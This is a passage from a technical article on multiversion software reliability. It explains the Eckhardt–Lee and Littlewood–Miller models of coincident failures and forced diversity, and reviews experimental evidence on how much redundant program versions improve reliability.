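P_N = Σ Q(x) [ Σ C(N, k) θ(x)ᵏ (1 − θ(x))ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], with k running from m to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose the k versions that fail. For three versions, the expression in square brackets is 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³. Replacing θ(x) with p turns P_N into the usual calculation for independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee concluded that anyone who uses that calculation for software implicitly assumes that all inputs are equally difficult.

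For their mild population, the two calculations give very different answers:

| Versions in the vote | With varying difficulty | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 17 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |

A developer would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Using more reliable versions does not necessarily solve this problem. In the population where an average version fails only once in two million inputs, reaching the same target takes nine versions, compared with three under independence.

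In these examples, adding versions at least helps. It stops helping if there are inputs on which more than half of the possible programs fail. With very many versions, the proportion that fails on x comes close to θ(x), so the majority is almost certain to be wrong wherever θ(x) exceeds 0.5. As N grows, P_N approaches the probability of such inputs plus half the probability of inputs where θ(x) is exactly 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, this limit kept the system's failure probability from falling below 5 × 10⁻⁶.

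Adding versions does not always make a majority vote less likely to fail. Eckhardt and Lee found a population for which seven versions were the best choice. The same is true of a simple population in which one input in 10,000 has a difficulty of 0.1, one in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.6, and every program handles the rest correctly.

| Versions in the vote | System failures per million inputs |
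|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 |
| 3 | 9.28 |
| 5 | 7.68 |
| 7 | 7.37 |
| 9 | 7.42 |
| 21 | 8.26 |
| Limit | 10.00 |

At first, adding versions corrects more failures on the easier inputs than it adds on the inputs where 60% of programs fail, so the total falls. By seven versions, few failures remain on the easier inputs, while the majority vote keeps getting worse on the hard ones. If programs failed only on these hard inputs, adding versions would increase failures from the start. On each of them, a single version fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three with probability 0.648, and a majority vote of five with probability 0.683. Eckhardt and Lee also gave this case as an example, though they thought it perhaps highly unlikely in practice.

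They also found a condition under which voting helps on average. Moving from one version to three reduces the failure probability by 0.048 on an input of difficulty 0.4 and increases it by the same amount on an input of difficulty 0.6. The gain at any distance below 0.5 equals the loss at the same distance above it. Voting is therefore at least as good as a single version if difficulties below 0.5 are at least as probable as those the same distance above it. This condition holds whenever no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. It is sufficient but not necessary, and an average failure probability below 0.5 does not guarantee that it holds.

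The harm comes from the voting rule. A system that needs only one of its N versions to work fails on x with probability θ(x)ᴺ, provided that whatever combines the outputs is reliable. Adding versions to such a system can waste money, but it never increases the probability of failure.

### Averages and particular pairs

The formula p² + Var(θ) gives an average over all the pairs of versions that two teams might write. In the toy problem with four programs, this average is 0.0037, but a particular pair can do much better or much worse. Program 4 never fails on an input where another program fails. There is a 42% chance that exactly one team writes Program 4, in which case the two versions never fail together. There is a 36% chance that each team writes Program 2 or Program 3. These two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second version adds nothing.

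Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about pairs with no failures in common. Such a pair fails together less often than it would if its failures were independent, but it does not refute the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. Even if all inputs are equally difficult, a particular pair may not fail together exactly as often as the product of its failure probabilities. Judging an existing pair is a separate problem.

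Knight and Leveson's pairs of programs also varied widely, but we can use their data to estimate the average in the formula. The 27 versions form 351 pairs, and an input on which four versions fail counts as a joint failure for six of those pairs. Adding up the published counts in this way gives 4,550 joint failures, or about 13 per pair in a million inputs. Squaring the average failure probability of 0.0007 gives an expected count of about 0.5. The average pair therefore failed together about 26 times as often as p² predicts, but still far less often than the average single version failed.

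This agrees with the model but tests it only weakly, because Eckhardt and Lee did not predict how large the variance would be, and with identical development processes their formula rules out only an average below p². The model adds an explanation of how programmers who never communicated could produce correlated failures.

### Random teams and a fixed usage profile

The proof assumes that versions are random draws from one population. No project selects its programmers at random from everyone who could do the work. Eckhardt and Lee conceded that experiments would seldom meet the strict conditions of a random sample, but they thought the assumption gave a meaningful way to interpret results when judging the method over many projects rather than one system.

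Under the assumption, every team also has the same difficulty function. Teams that use different languages or methods may struggle with different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to cover this.

The usage profile must also stay fixed, because p and the variance both depend on how often each input occurs. Suppose an installation receives every hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's mild population twice as often. Single and joint failure rates both double, while p², the joint failure rate that independence predicts, quadruples. The pair now fails together about 72 times as often as independence predicts, instead of 145, even though the programs have not changed. A measured degree of dependence therefore depends on both the programs and how they are used, so an engineer cannot safely apply it to another installation.

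Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that successive inputs are independent draws from the same profile. This is reasonable for a reactor protection system, where Littlewood and colleagues treat an entire emergency as one input and months may pass between emergencies. It is less reasonable for a controller that reads almost the same sensor values many times a second. Ammann and Knight found that the inputs on which a program fails can form solid patches. A controller whose inputs enter a patch may fail many times in a row, and if two versions' patches overlap, both versions may fail for as long as the inputs stay in the overlap. The formula for a single input still holds on average, but multiplying the chances of success on successive inputs does not give the chance of getting through a whole flight.

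### What makes an input difficult?

The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is defined as the proportion of versions that fail on it, so it would be circular to say that programs fail on an input because it is difficult. The theorem is not circular, because it assumes that more of the possible programs fail on some inputs than on others and derives a consequence for pairs of programs. But it does not identify the difficult inputs or explain why they are difficult.

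The launch interceptor faults included an overlooked case in the geometry, a gap in the specification, and unrelated mistakes that showed up in the same special case. All of these raise θ on certain inputs, and the formula does not distinguish between them, although they need different remedies.

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model does not depend on why some inputs are harder than others. They left the causes open and called for work to identify them, which they expected to benefit software engineering in general. Ron and colleagues present the argument as one about programmers who misread a problem in the same way because they share training, a language or reference material. That is a plausible cause, but the model does not require it.

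The function is also hard to measure. Estimating θ for even one input requires running many separately written programs on it, and a new project has only two or three. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, therefore call the model essentially conceptual. It explains why failures are dependent, but engineers can't use it to predict how dependent they will be. Measurement is possible with a large enough collection of programs, and Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004), in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, measured a difficulty function, which had until then been an abstract concept. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reported that the failures of programs written by language models are more strongly correlated on edge cases, as we would expect if those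 inputs are harder.

### When teams are not really separate

The model so far assumes that the teams have no contact, which is rare in real projects. Teams may talk to each other, receive the same corrections to the specification, run the same tests or use the same library. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the model to such cases. They use the term "common influence" for anything that affects both developments and may vary unpredictably.

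A shared influence on development can make failures dependent even if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose there is a one-half probability that a client will move the deadline earlier. A version fails on any given input with probability 0.02 if the deadline stays the same and 0.06 if it moves, so the average is 0.04 on every input. Two teams with separate clients and deadlines would both fail on a given input with probability 0.04² = 0.0016. If they share a deadline, the probability is 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.002. The reasoning is the same as for the two coins, but here the hidden condition is an event during development.

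For two teams working under identical conditions, Salako and Strigini's result amounts to

P(both fail) = p² + variance of difficulty between inputs + average variance due to common influences

Neither variance can be negative, so Eckhardt and Lee's warning is even stronger if the teams are not really separate. If the teams work under different conditions, the variances become covariances, which can be negative.

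Programmers who attended similar schools and read the same books may have the same blind spots, which make certain inputs difficult for each of them separately. That difficulty is already part of θ, so shared education does not count as a common influence in this sense, and keeping the teams apart will not remove its effect. Letting students use any textbook, as Knight and Leveson did, was therefore compatible with independent draws.

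Whether a shared tool adds to input difficulty or counts as a common influence depends on what one takes as given. If every team is certain to use a particular compiler, its faults make some inputs more difficult. If the project manager instead picks one compiler at random for both teams, the choice is a common influence. The same applies to shared code. Knight and Leveson required all their students to use the same function for comparing real numbers, so a fault in it would have been present in every version, even if the students worked independently.

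Removing a common influence helps only if the rest of the process stays the same. Popov and Littlewood showed that two otherwise isolated versions are more likely to fail together if they share a set of tests than if each gets its own set, generated by the same method. Salako and Strigini later generalized this to any number of testing stages and to teams that are not fully isolated. But a manager who dropped the shared tests without replacing them might end up with two worse programs and a less reliable system. Similarly, correcting an error in the specification removes a likely cause of shared faults, but the wording of the correction may lead all the teams to see the problem in the same way.

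A single experiment cannot fully separate failures caused by shared guidance from failures caused by difficult inputs. When a question exposed a flaw in the launch interceptor specification, all 27 students received the same answer. If an answer led several of them into the same mistake, the resulting failures would look the same in the data as failures on an inherently difficult input. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat the whole project several times, with new questions and answers, and see whether programs failed on the same inputs each time.

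## Can teams be made to fail on different inputs?

Eckhardt and Lee's warning applies to teams that share one difficulty function. *Forced diversity* means requiring the teams to use different algorithms, languages, tools or tests, as well as keeping them apart, in the hope that one version will work where the other is likely to fail. Littlewood and Miller modelled this mathematically in 1989 and found that two versions built this way can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

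### Two methods, two difficulty functions

In Littlewood and Miller's model, a method is the set of constraints that a manager places on a team. It affects which programs the team is likely to write. Let P_A(π) be the probability that a team using method A writes program π, and P_B(π) the same probability for method B. Each method has its own difficulty function:

θA(x) = Σ P_A(π) v(π, x)

θB(x) = Σ P_B(π) v(π, x)

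As before, v(π, x) is 1 if program π fails on input x and 0 otherwise. pA and pB are the average failure probabilities of the two kinds of version, weighted by the usage profile.

If the teams have no contact, the chance that both versions fail on a given input x is θA(x)θB(x). The chance that both fail on the next input is the average of this product, Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x). Independence would require it to equal pA·pB, and the difference between the two is the covariance of the difficulty functions:

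Cov(θA, θB) = Σ Q(x) (θA(x) − pA)(θB(x) − pB)

= Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) − pA·pB

Therefore

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

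In a hypothetical example, two kinds of input are equally common. Versions written by method A fail with probability 0.01 on the first kind and 0.03 on the second, and for method B the probabilities are reversed.

| | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, method A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One version, method B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both fail, two A versions | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
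| Both fail, one A and one B | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. For two versions built by method A, the probability is 0.0005, because the variance of θA adds 0.0001. For a mixed pair it is 0.0003, because the covariance is −0.0001. In the best possible case, no input is difficult for both methods, so the versions in a mixed pair never fail together, although each may be faulty.

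Negative covariance is harder to achieve than this example suggests, because real programs handle most inputs correctly whatever the method. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for method A, a different 1% are hard for method B, and a version fails with probability 0.02 on its own method's hard inputs and never on the others. If the two sets of hard inputs share a tenth of their members, the pair fails together on 0.4 inputs in a million. That is a tenth of the rate for two versions built by the same method, but ten times the rate expected if the versions failed independently. To match independence, the two sets could share only a hundredth of their members.

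The launch interceptor programs give a rough idea of the covariance when nobody tries very hard to make it negative. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, treated the two universities as a very weak form of forced diversity. Virginia's versions failed on an average of 433 inputs in a million, and Irvine's on 837. If failures were independent, a pair with one version from each university would fail together on about 0.36 inputs in a million. The actual average was 10.9, almost all of it due to positive covariance. Littlewood and Miller also found a positive correlation in this experiment's data. They found a negative one in an experiment where Knight and Ammann had deliberately planted faults in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

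### When are two methods better than one?

A manager will rarely be able to show that the covariance is negative. But there is a weaker result that does not depend on its sign. The square of a difference cannot be negative, so

Σ Q(x) (θA(x) − θB(x))² ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) ≤ ½ [Σ Q(x) θA(x)² + Σ Q(x) θB(x)²]

The left side is the chance that a mixed pair fails, and the right side is the average of the chances that an all-A pair and an all-B pair fail. If all-A and all-B pairs are equally likely to fail, a mixed pair is no more likely to fail than either, and it is less likely to fail unless each input that can occur is equally difficult for both methods. A manager who has no reason to prefer an all-A pair to an all-B pair should therefore use one version of each.

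The condition concerns pairs, not single versions. Even when single versions are equally reliable, a pair with different difficulty functions can be less reliable than a pair with the same function. Littlewood and colleagues write that the mixed pair will always be more reliable, which is not quite right. Suppose method A fails with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03, as before, and method B fails with probabilities 0 and 0.04. Both average 0.02, but a mixed pair fails with probability 0.0006, compared with 0.0005 for two A versions and 0.0008 for two B versions.

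A mixed pair can also fail less often than independence predicts and still be worse than using the better method for both versions. If method B's failure probabilities are the reverse of A's but three times as high, at 0.09 and 0.03, the mixed pair fails with probability 0.0009. Independence predicts 0.0012 for these two versions, but 0.0009 is still nearly twice the probability of failure when both versions use method A. Conversely, two methods that are each worse than A will never fail together if one fails only on the first kind of input and the other only on the second.

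The same principle holds with more versions, provided the system needs only one of them to work. Littlewood and Miller proved that if the methods are otherwise interchangeable, it is best to use every method and divide the versions among them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

It does not hold for a majority vote. A counterexample has three methods and three rare inputs, each of which occurs once in a million. Method A's versions fail with probability 0.9 on the first and second inputs, B's on the second and third, and C's on the first and third. Each method's versions handle all other inputs correctly.

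| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 1.80 |
| Majority vote, three versions by one method | 1.94 |
| Majority vote, one version by each method | 2.43 |

If each of the three versions is written by a different method, two of them are likely to fail on any given hard input and outvote the third. A one-out-of-two system would benefit from using two of these methods. Two versions written by the same method would fail together 1.62 times in a million, but two written by different methods would do so only 0.81 times, because the methods share only one hard input.

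### Choosing programs and choosing inputs

In the model, development selects a program at random, and operation selects an input at random. Littlewood and Miller noticed that the mathematics stays the same if these two choices swap places, and they called this duality.

It is easiest to see in the earlier toy problem, in which four possible programs each either worked or failed on five inputs. Averaging down a column of that table, weighted by how likely each program is, gives the difficulty of an input. Averaging along a row, weighted by the usage profile, gives the failure probability of a program:

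φ(π) = Σ Q(x) v(π, x), summed over all inputs x

This is 0.0055 for Program 1, 0.0085 for Programs 2 and 3, and 0.0005 for Program 4. The average over programs is 0.0058, the same p as before.

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns two programs that receive one input. Its dual concerns one program that receives two inputs, drawn independently:

P(the program fails on both) = p² + Var(φ)

In the toy problem, the probability that the same program fails on two separate inputs is 0.000046, compared with a p² of 0.000034. If a program fails and isn't corrected, the chance that it fails on the next input rises from 0.0058 to 0.0080. The first failure suggests that the program is weak, just as a failure by one of two versions suggests that the input they share is hard. If the two inputs come from different usage profiles, as when the same program is installed at two plants, the variance becomes a covariance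 here as well.

### The same result for hardware

Redundant hardware also fails together more often than independence predicts. Engineers traditionally allowed for this with a single number, the β-factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 report by the UK Atomic Energy Authority in which values ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. The report found that for a two-out-of-three system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, each component would realistically need a failure probability below 0.005. If failures were independent, 0.018 would be enough. Using one number assumes that common failures remain a fixed share of all failures however reliable the components become, and Littlewood found little hard evidence for this assumption.

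In 1987 R. P. Hughes proposed a different model, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. In his model, the probability that a component fails varies with its operating conditions, including how well people maintain it. For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps of the same type, either of which is sufficient. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Operating conditions play the part that inputs play in software, and variance in how stressful they are adds to the chance that both pumps fail.

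The probability that both pumps fail depends on how the failure probability varies across conditions, as well as on its average. Suppose each pump fails with an average probability of 0.1. If one set of conditions in ten stops every pump and the other nine stop none, both pumps fail with probability 0.1. If each pump instead has a 0.1 chance of failing under all conditions, independently of the other, both fail with probability 0.01.

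Littlewood extended Hughes's model to two types of component, as he and Miller had extended Eckhardt and Lee's to two methods. The types might have different designs, or come from manufacturers whose tests eliminate different weaknesses. The probability that both components fail is again the product of their average failure probabilities plus a covariance, taken over operating conditions. A pump may fail today and work tomorrow under the same conditions, whereas a program that fails on an input fails on it every time. Littlewood therefore replaced the ones and zeros of v(π, x) with probabilities, which left the rest of the argument almost unchanged.

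Littlewood illustrated the result with invented records of 20 demands on a system containing two components of each type. From these he estimated that a pair of type A components would fail with probability 0.091, a pair of type B with 0.076, and a mixed pair with 0.066. The mixed pair was the least likely to fail, but its failure probability was still more than twice the 0.029 that independence would predict. To keep the example simple, he treated each pattern of failures as a separate set of conditions, which he admitted was unrealistic.

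Hardware engineers can use such a model to make actual estimates because they may have records of many similar components under relatively few kinds of conditions, including records from other systems. Software projects produce too few versions to make these estimates.

### How separate should the teams be?

Littlewood and Miller assumed that the teams had no contact. Salako and Strigini added common influences, such as a shared deadline or shared tests. For two different methods, their result is

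P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB) + average covariance due to common influences

They proved that the preference for a mixed pair survives this change. If two versions built with method A would be as reliable on average as two built with method B, then one of each is at least as reliable on average, even if the teams share influences. The proof applies to one-out-of-two systems and to averages over all the pairs that the teams might produce. It does not establish how much reliability a mixed pair gains. If the two methods do not make equally good pairs, forcing diversity does not guarantee any improvement, even over two isolated teams using the same method.

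Whether to remove a common influence is a separate decision. If the teams use the same method, removing it does no harm as long as nothing else changes. If their methods differ, Salako and Strigini also required that the shared influence not tend to make any input harder for one team while making it easier for the other, whatever the other influences are. A shared deadline that may move would usually meet this condition, because less time makes every input harder for both teams.

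Keeping everything else the same is difficult. For example, if one version were bought ready-made, its developers wouldn't have shared the other team's deadline, but they may also have developed it quite differently, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

If the influence helps one team where it hinders the other, separating the teams makes them more likely to fail together. In Salako and Strigini's example, a manager lets the teams choose their own algorithms but does not allow them to choose the same one. Suppose there are two suitable algorithms, which fail on a certain input with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03. Two isolated teams that each pick at random will both fail on that input with probability 0.02² = 0.0004. If the manager ensures that their choices differ, the probability falls to 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. Each team is still equally likely to use either algorithm, so neither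 version is any better on average, and the improvement comes entirely from coordinating the teams' choices.

Complete isolation is therefore not always best, although engineers have sometimes treated it as essential. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that there is a third option, which is to develop two versions and let the teams communicate. The teams' mistakes may then be more alike but far fewer, and the resulting pair could be better than either two isolated versions or a single version. Their theorems cannot determine when this happens, because it depends on how many errors the communication removes and how many it spreads.

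### Choosing without knowing which method is better

A manager may suspect that one method is worse for the project without knowing which. Popov and colleagues found that forcing diversity is then often the safer choice, even though nobody can predict its actual effect.

They considered the risk that a finished pair misses a reliability target, such as a maximum failure probability. A one-out-of-two system fails only on inputs where both versions fail, so it can miss the target only if both versions miss it. In the worst case, the pair misses the target whenever both versions do.

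Let qA be the probability that a version by method A misses the target, and qB the same probability for the worse method, B. If the manager requires one version of each, the worst-case risk is qA·qB. If the teams choose for themselves, and each independently picks A with probability α, the worst-case risk is (αqA + (1 − α)qB)². Taking square roots and solving for α shows that free choice is better only if

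α > 1 / (1 + √(qA/qB))

Since qA is smaller than qB, the right side is always more than one half. Forcing diversity therefore gives the better guarantee whenever the teams are at least as likely to pick the worse method as the better one. If qA is 0.02 and qB is 0.2, they would have to pick the better method more than 76% of the time for free choice to give the better guarantee.

| How the teams' methods are chosen | Worst-case risk of missing the target |
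|---|---|
| Both use the worse method | 0.0400 |
| Each picks either method with equal probability | 0.0121 |
| Each picks the better method 70% of the time | 0.0055 |
| One version by each method | 0.0040 |
| Both use the better method | 0.0004 |

If teams pick the better method 70% of the time, forcing diversity can raise the worst-case risk by at most about a fifth, whatever the values of qA and qB. But it can reduce the risk by a large factor if one method is much worse than the other.

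These figures are for guarantees, not actual risks, and are based on the assumption that the teams work independently. They also leave out the main reason for using different methods, which is to make the versions fail on different inputs. A manager who does know which method is better therefore faces a dilemma. Using it for both versions gives the best guarantee, ten times better than a mixed pair in this example, but gives up the chance that different methods would lead to fewer shared failures. Popov and colleagues had no theory to predict how large that chance is.

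### What can a manager vary?

In *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, Strigini (2007) advised choosing differences that target the mistakes a project's other precautions are least likely to prevent. He distinguished between misunderstood requirements, errors in turning a specification into code, and faults in the tools and hardware.

Using different compilers and processors is a relatively cheap defence against faults in the tools and hardware. Both Airbus and Boeing have used different processors in their redundant flight computers. But this does little about programmers' misunderstandings. If two programmers forget that 1900 was not a leap year, their programs will contain the same mistake even if they use different compilers and processors.

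Using a different programming language can also change which slips are likely. For example, some languages make it difficult or impossible to leave a function's result unassigned, as one launch interceptor programmer did. But such slips tended to be unique to one version, so preventing them improves that version without necessarily reducing joint failures. Experiments have since measured how much using different languages helps.

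Changing the algorithm comes closer to changing which inputs are hard. For example, a program that compares cosines has trouble with different angles than one that compares distances. But the launch interceptor programs whose programmers overlooked the 180-degree angle still failed together, even though they used different algorithms.

Giving teams different specifications may prevent some misunderstandings. Two groups can write separate formal specifications from the same engineering requirements, one for each team. Strigini cites psychological research in which essentially the same task became much easier or harder depending on how it was presented. Teams that see a problem divided up differently may therefore make different mistakes. A mistake in the original requirements will still reach both teams.

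Engineers can also have the programs measure different physical quantities, which is called functional diversity. An aircraft may have instruments that estimate altitude by different physical principles, and one reactor protection program might respond to temperature while another responds to pressure. This is a good defence against broken sensors, but design faults may still cause the programs to fail on the same inputs. An input to a protection system is a whole emergency, and an emergency that develops in an unexpected way may be difficult for both programs. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat functional diversity as a special kind of forced diversity, for which a claim of low correlation still needs evidence.

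Another option is to keep the program and vary its input. Ammann and Knight took launch interceptor programs that had failed and ran them again on slightly altered inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault, which is consistent with the very different sizes of the regions of failing inputs they had mapped. Small accidental differences can also help. In one study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software without synchronizing them exactly, the second copy survived 82% of the failures that software faults caused.

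For all these choices, experts know more about which mistakes a method encourages than about which inputs those mistakes affect. Strigini found neither a mathematical basis nor enough evidence for assuming that more varied faults lead to more varied failures. There was reason to doubt it, because unrelated mistakes in the launch interceptor programs sometimes caused joint failures and the shared cosine mistake rarely did. If two teams use different languages and testing methods but neither difference changes which inputs are hard, θA and θB will be the same and the pair will do no better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

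## How much reliability does redundancy still give?

Only experiments can measure how much a second or third version will improve a real system; the mathematical models do not predict it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that the known experiments confirm that diverse software is "on average" more reliable than a single version. The gain, defined as the failure probability of an average single version divided by that of an average redundant system, ranges from about 3 to about 100 across the experiments.

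### Twenty programs for an inertial sensor

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) describes the NASA study that Knight and Leveson had cited against their critics. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The program has to work out which of a set of redundant motion sensors have broken and calculate the acceleration from the others.

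Walker and Caglayan's *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (1991) reports the programs' failures on 920,746 inputs. No program failed on 92% of them. Exactly one program failed on 53,933 inputs, two on 21,173, and three or more on 372. Two very poor programs caused about 97% of all the failures, and the ten best failed three times in total.

The estimated gain from a majority vote among three of these versions depends on how one calculates the average. Bishop puts the gain at only 4. Walker and Caglayan's counts give a gain of about 13 if one averages over all 1,140 trios that the 20 programs can form, but nearly 5 if one uses Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a majority vote. The formula treats the 20 programs as representative of all the programs teams might write, so in effect it lets the same bad program appear twice in one trio.

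Trios also varied widely around the average. Bishop reports that 60% to 80% of them masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

Walker and Caglayan also tested whether taking each version from a different university improved reliability. It helped modestly in one calculation and made almost no difference in another. This was a weak form of diversity, because the universities had all worked from one specification and had to follow some of the same methods.

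### Flight control and commercial software

The University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell later ran an experiment with a flight-control program. Bishop reports that seven of the 12 versions he analysed had no known faults after the first acceptance test. The average trio had a gain of 13, or 58 if the voting system also corrected the internal values of a failed version. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so in any trio that included the twelfth, the other two could outvote it.

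The Iowa teams asked an average of 11 questions each about their specification, compared with 150 per team in the NASA experiment. A clearer specification may explain part of the better result. But the Iowa experiment also used a different task and far more extensive acceptance tests, so the comparison does not show how much the specification contributed.

Professional programmers are expensive, so experiments that employ them usually have only two or three versions. Littlewood and colleagues describe one from 1985 in which industrial designers and programmers built a recovery block. In a recovery block, a second program takes over if the first one's result fails an acceptance test. This masked about 70% of the failures that the first program would have had alone, reducing failures by a factor of a little over 3. The second program did not need all the functions of the first, so it could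 cost less.

Another approach is to compare products that companies have already written for the same purpose. van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, recounts two such studies. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran nine commercial packages for processing seismic data on the same input with the same settings. The results differed in the first or second decimal place, and Hatton and Roberts attributed all the differences to software errors. Ilir Gashi examined bug reports for four database servers and found very few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two. This is encouraging for combining database servers, but van der Meulen points out that it is hard to calculate a reliability gain from such studies. A list of bugs, for example, does not show how often each one will cause a failure.

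### Thousands of contest programs

Van der Meulen found a much larger supply of programs at the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid in Spain. The site publishes programming problems, accepts solutions from anyone, and automatically marks them right or wrong. By May 2004 it had received more than 2.5 million submissions for about 1,500 problems, mostly from people of university age. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification.

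With so many programs, van der Meulen could calculate how often a random pair would fail together. To see how this changed as the programs got better, he removed the least reliable ones from the pool step by step and recalculated the gain from pairing each time. For most problems, he used 2,500 or 10,000 test inputs.

Pairs failed together about as often as independence predicts when the pool of versions was unreliable. When the pool was reliable, a pair failed on average about 100 times less often than a single version, which is a large improvement but far less than independence would give. For example, if each version fails once in 10,000 inputs, a pair would fail once in 100 million inputs if the failures were independent, but once in a million with a 100-fold improvement.

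A gain of 100 does not necessarily mean that the faulty programs were very different, because many programs in a reliable pool have no faults that the tests can reveal. Van der Meulen tested 11,519 C and C++ solutions to one of the problems, which involves sequences made by repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one. Of these solutions, 5,368 were correct, 5,901 failed on more than a tenth of the inputs, and only 250 were in between. Suppose we keep the correct programs and those 250. Even if all 250 had the same fault, a random pair would have a gain of 22, because a faulty program would usually have a correct partner.

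The faults were quite varied. The 8,069 incorrect first attempts at this problem failed on 1,012 different sets of inputs. But only a few of these sets were common, and a few faults largely determined which inputs were difficult. Many of the sets were also scattered, unlike the solid patches Ammann and Knight mapped for the launch interceptor programs.

A pair of versions written in different languages, chosen from C, C++ and Pascal, was only somewhat more reliable than a pair written in one language. The language did affect which mistakes programmers made. Pascal programmers made almost none in loops that repeat an operation a set number of times, while C and C++ programmers made many kinds. But preventing these mistakes in one version evidently did little to prevent the mistakes that both versions shared.

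The C and C++ solutions just described were small, averaging 37 lines. Programmers could also keep resubmitting until the site accepted their work, which is not how companies debug safety-critical software. Van der Meulen's study is therefore better evidence of how the gain changes with reliability than of how large the gain would be in a reactor or an aircraft.

### How similar are the results?

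The published counts for the launch interceptor and inertial sensor programs allow a direct comparison. The measured gains in this table are averages over every possible pair or trio of programs.

| | Launch interceptor | Inertial sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of versions | 27 | 20 |
| Failure probability of an average version | 0.0007 | 0.0053 |
| Gain from a pair if failures were independent | 1,420 | 190 |
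| Measured gain from a pair | 54 | 38 |
| Measured gain from a majority vote of three | 19 | 13 |

The measured gains are similar, though they would differ greatly if the versions failed independently. A vote of three gives about a third of the gain of a pair, despite using one more version, because it fails if any two of the three fail together, and there are three such pairs. A pair is therefore the better choice wherever either version can act alone.

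Other estimates of the gain from the launch interceptor trios differ. Littlewood and colleagues put it at about ten, while van der Meulen cites a later paper by Knight and Leveson that found 20 to 50.

Redundancy reduced the average failure rate in every experiment that measured it, but for the reliable programs the reduction was much smaller than it would have been if the versions failed independently. The size of the reduction is much harder to generalize from one task to another, because it depends on how many versions are already free of faults, how good the specification is, and how the program turns its internal calculations into an output.

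### Where the shared failures come from

Testing is less likely to catch mistakes in the specification than mistakes in the code. Bishop reports on a German experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. It was incomplete or ambiguous, so the programmers had to guess, and sometimes two of them made the same wrong guess.

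The result was more extreme in the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), where experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Researchers compared the versions, and every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. But five of these faults appeared in only one version, and only two appeared in two. Separate teams can therefore offer some protection against an incomplete or ambiguous specification, because they may misunderstand it differently, but they offer none if it clearly states the wrong requirement.

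Other failures come from a special case that several teams overlook. In the NASA experiment, the sensors were on four faces of a unit, and the program compared each pair of faces, making six comparisons. If one face was faulty, the three comparisons involving it could be out of tolerance. Occasionally a fourth comparison, between two good faces, was also out of tolerance. Walker and Caglayan found that five teams' programs mishandled this case. Two declared that the whole system had failed, two did not identify the faulty face, and the fifth went wrong for only three of the 15 possible combinations. All five programs failed together on 47 inputs.

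Sharing a misconception does not always lead to shared failures, however. Three teams wrongly assumed that any three comparisons out of tolerance must have a face in common. In one of their programs, this mistake never caused a failure on the same input as it did in the other two. But that program also mishandled the case of four comparisons, and this second mistake made it fail on every input where the shared misconception affected the others.

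Such overlaps between unrelated mistakes were common. Walker and Caglayan attributed the dependence in 14 pairs of versions to related mistakes and listed another 17 pairs in which unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. For example, several different errors in geometry and in setting thresholds were likely to matter only when the sensors were badly misaligned or the tolerance was very small. Bishop describes two other faults from the same experiment, both in the code that detects broken sensors. One program might use too many sensors and another too few, but both would start to give wrong answers when a sensor broke.

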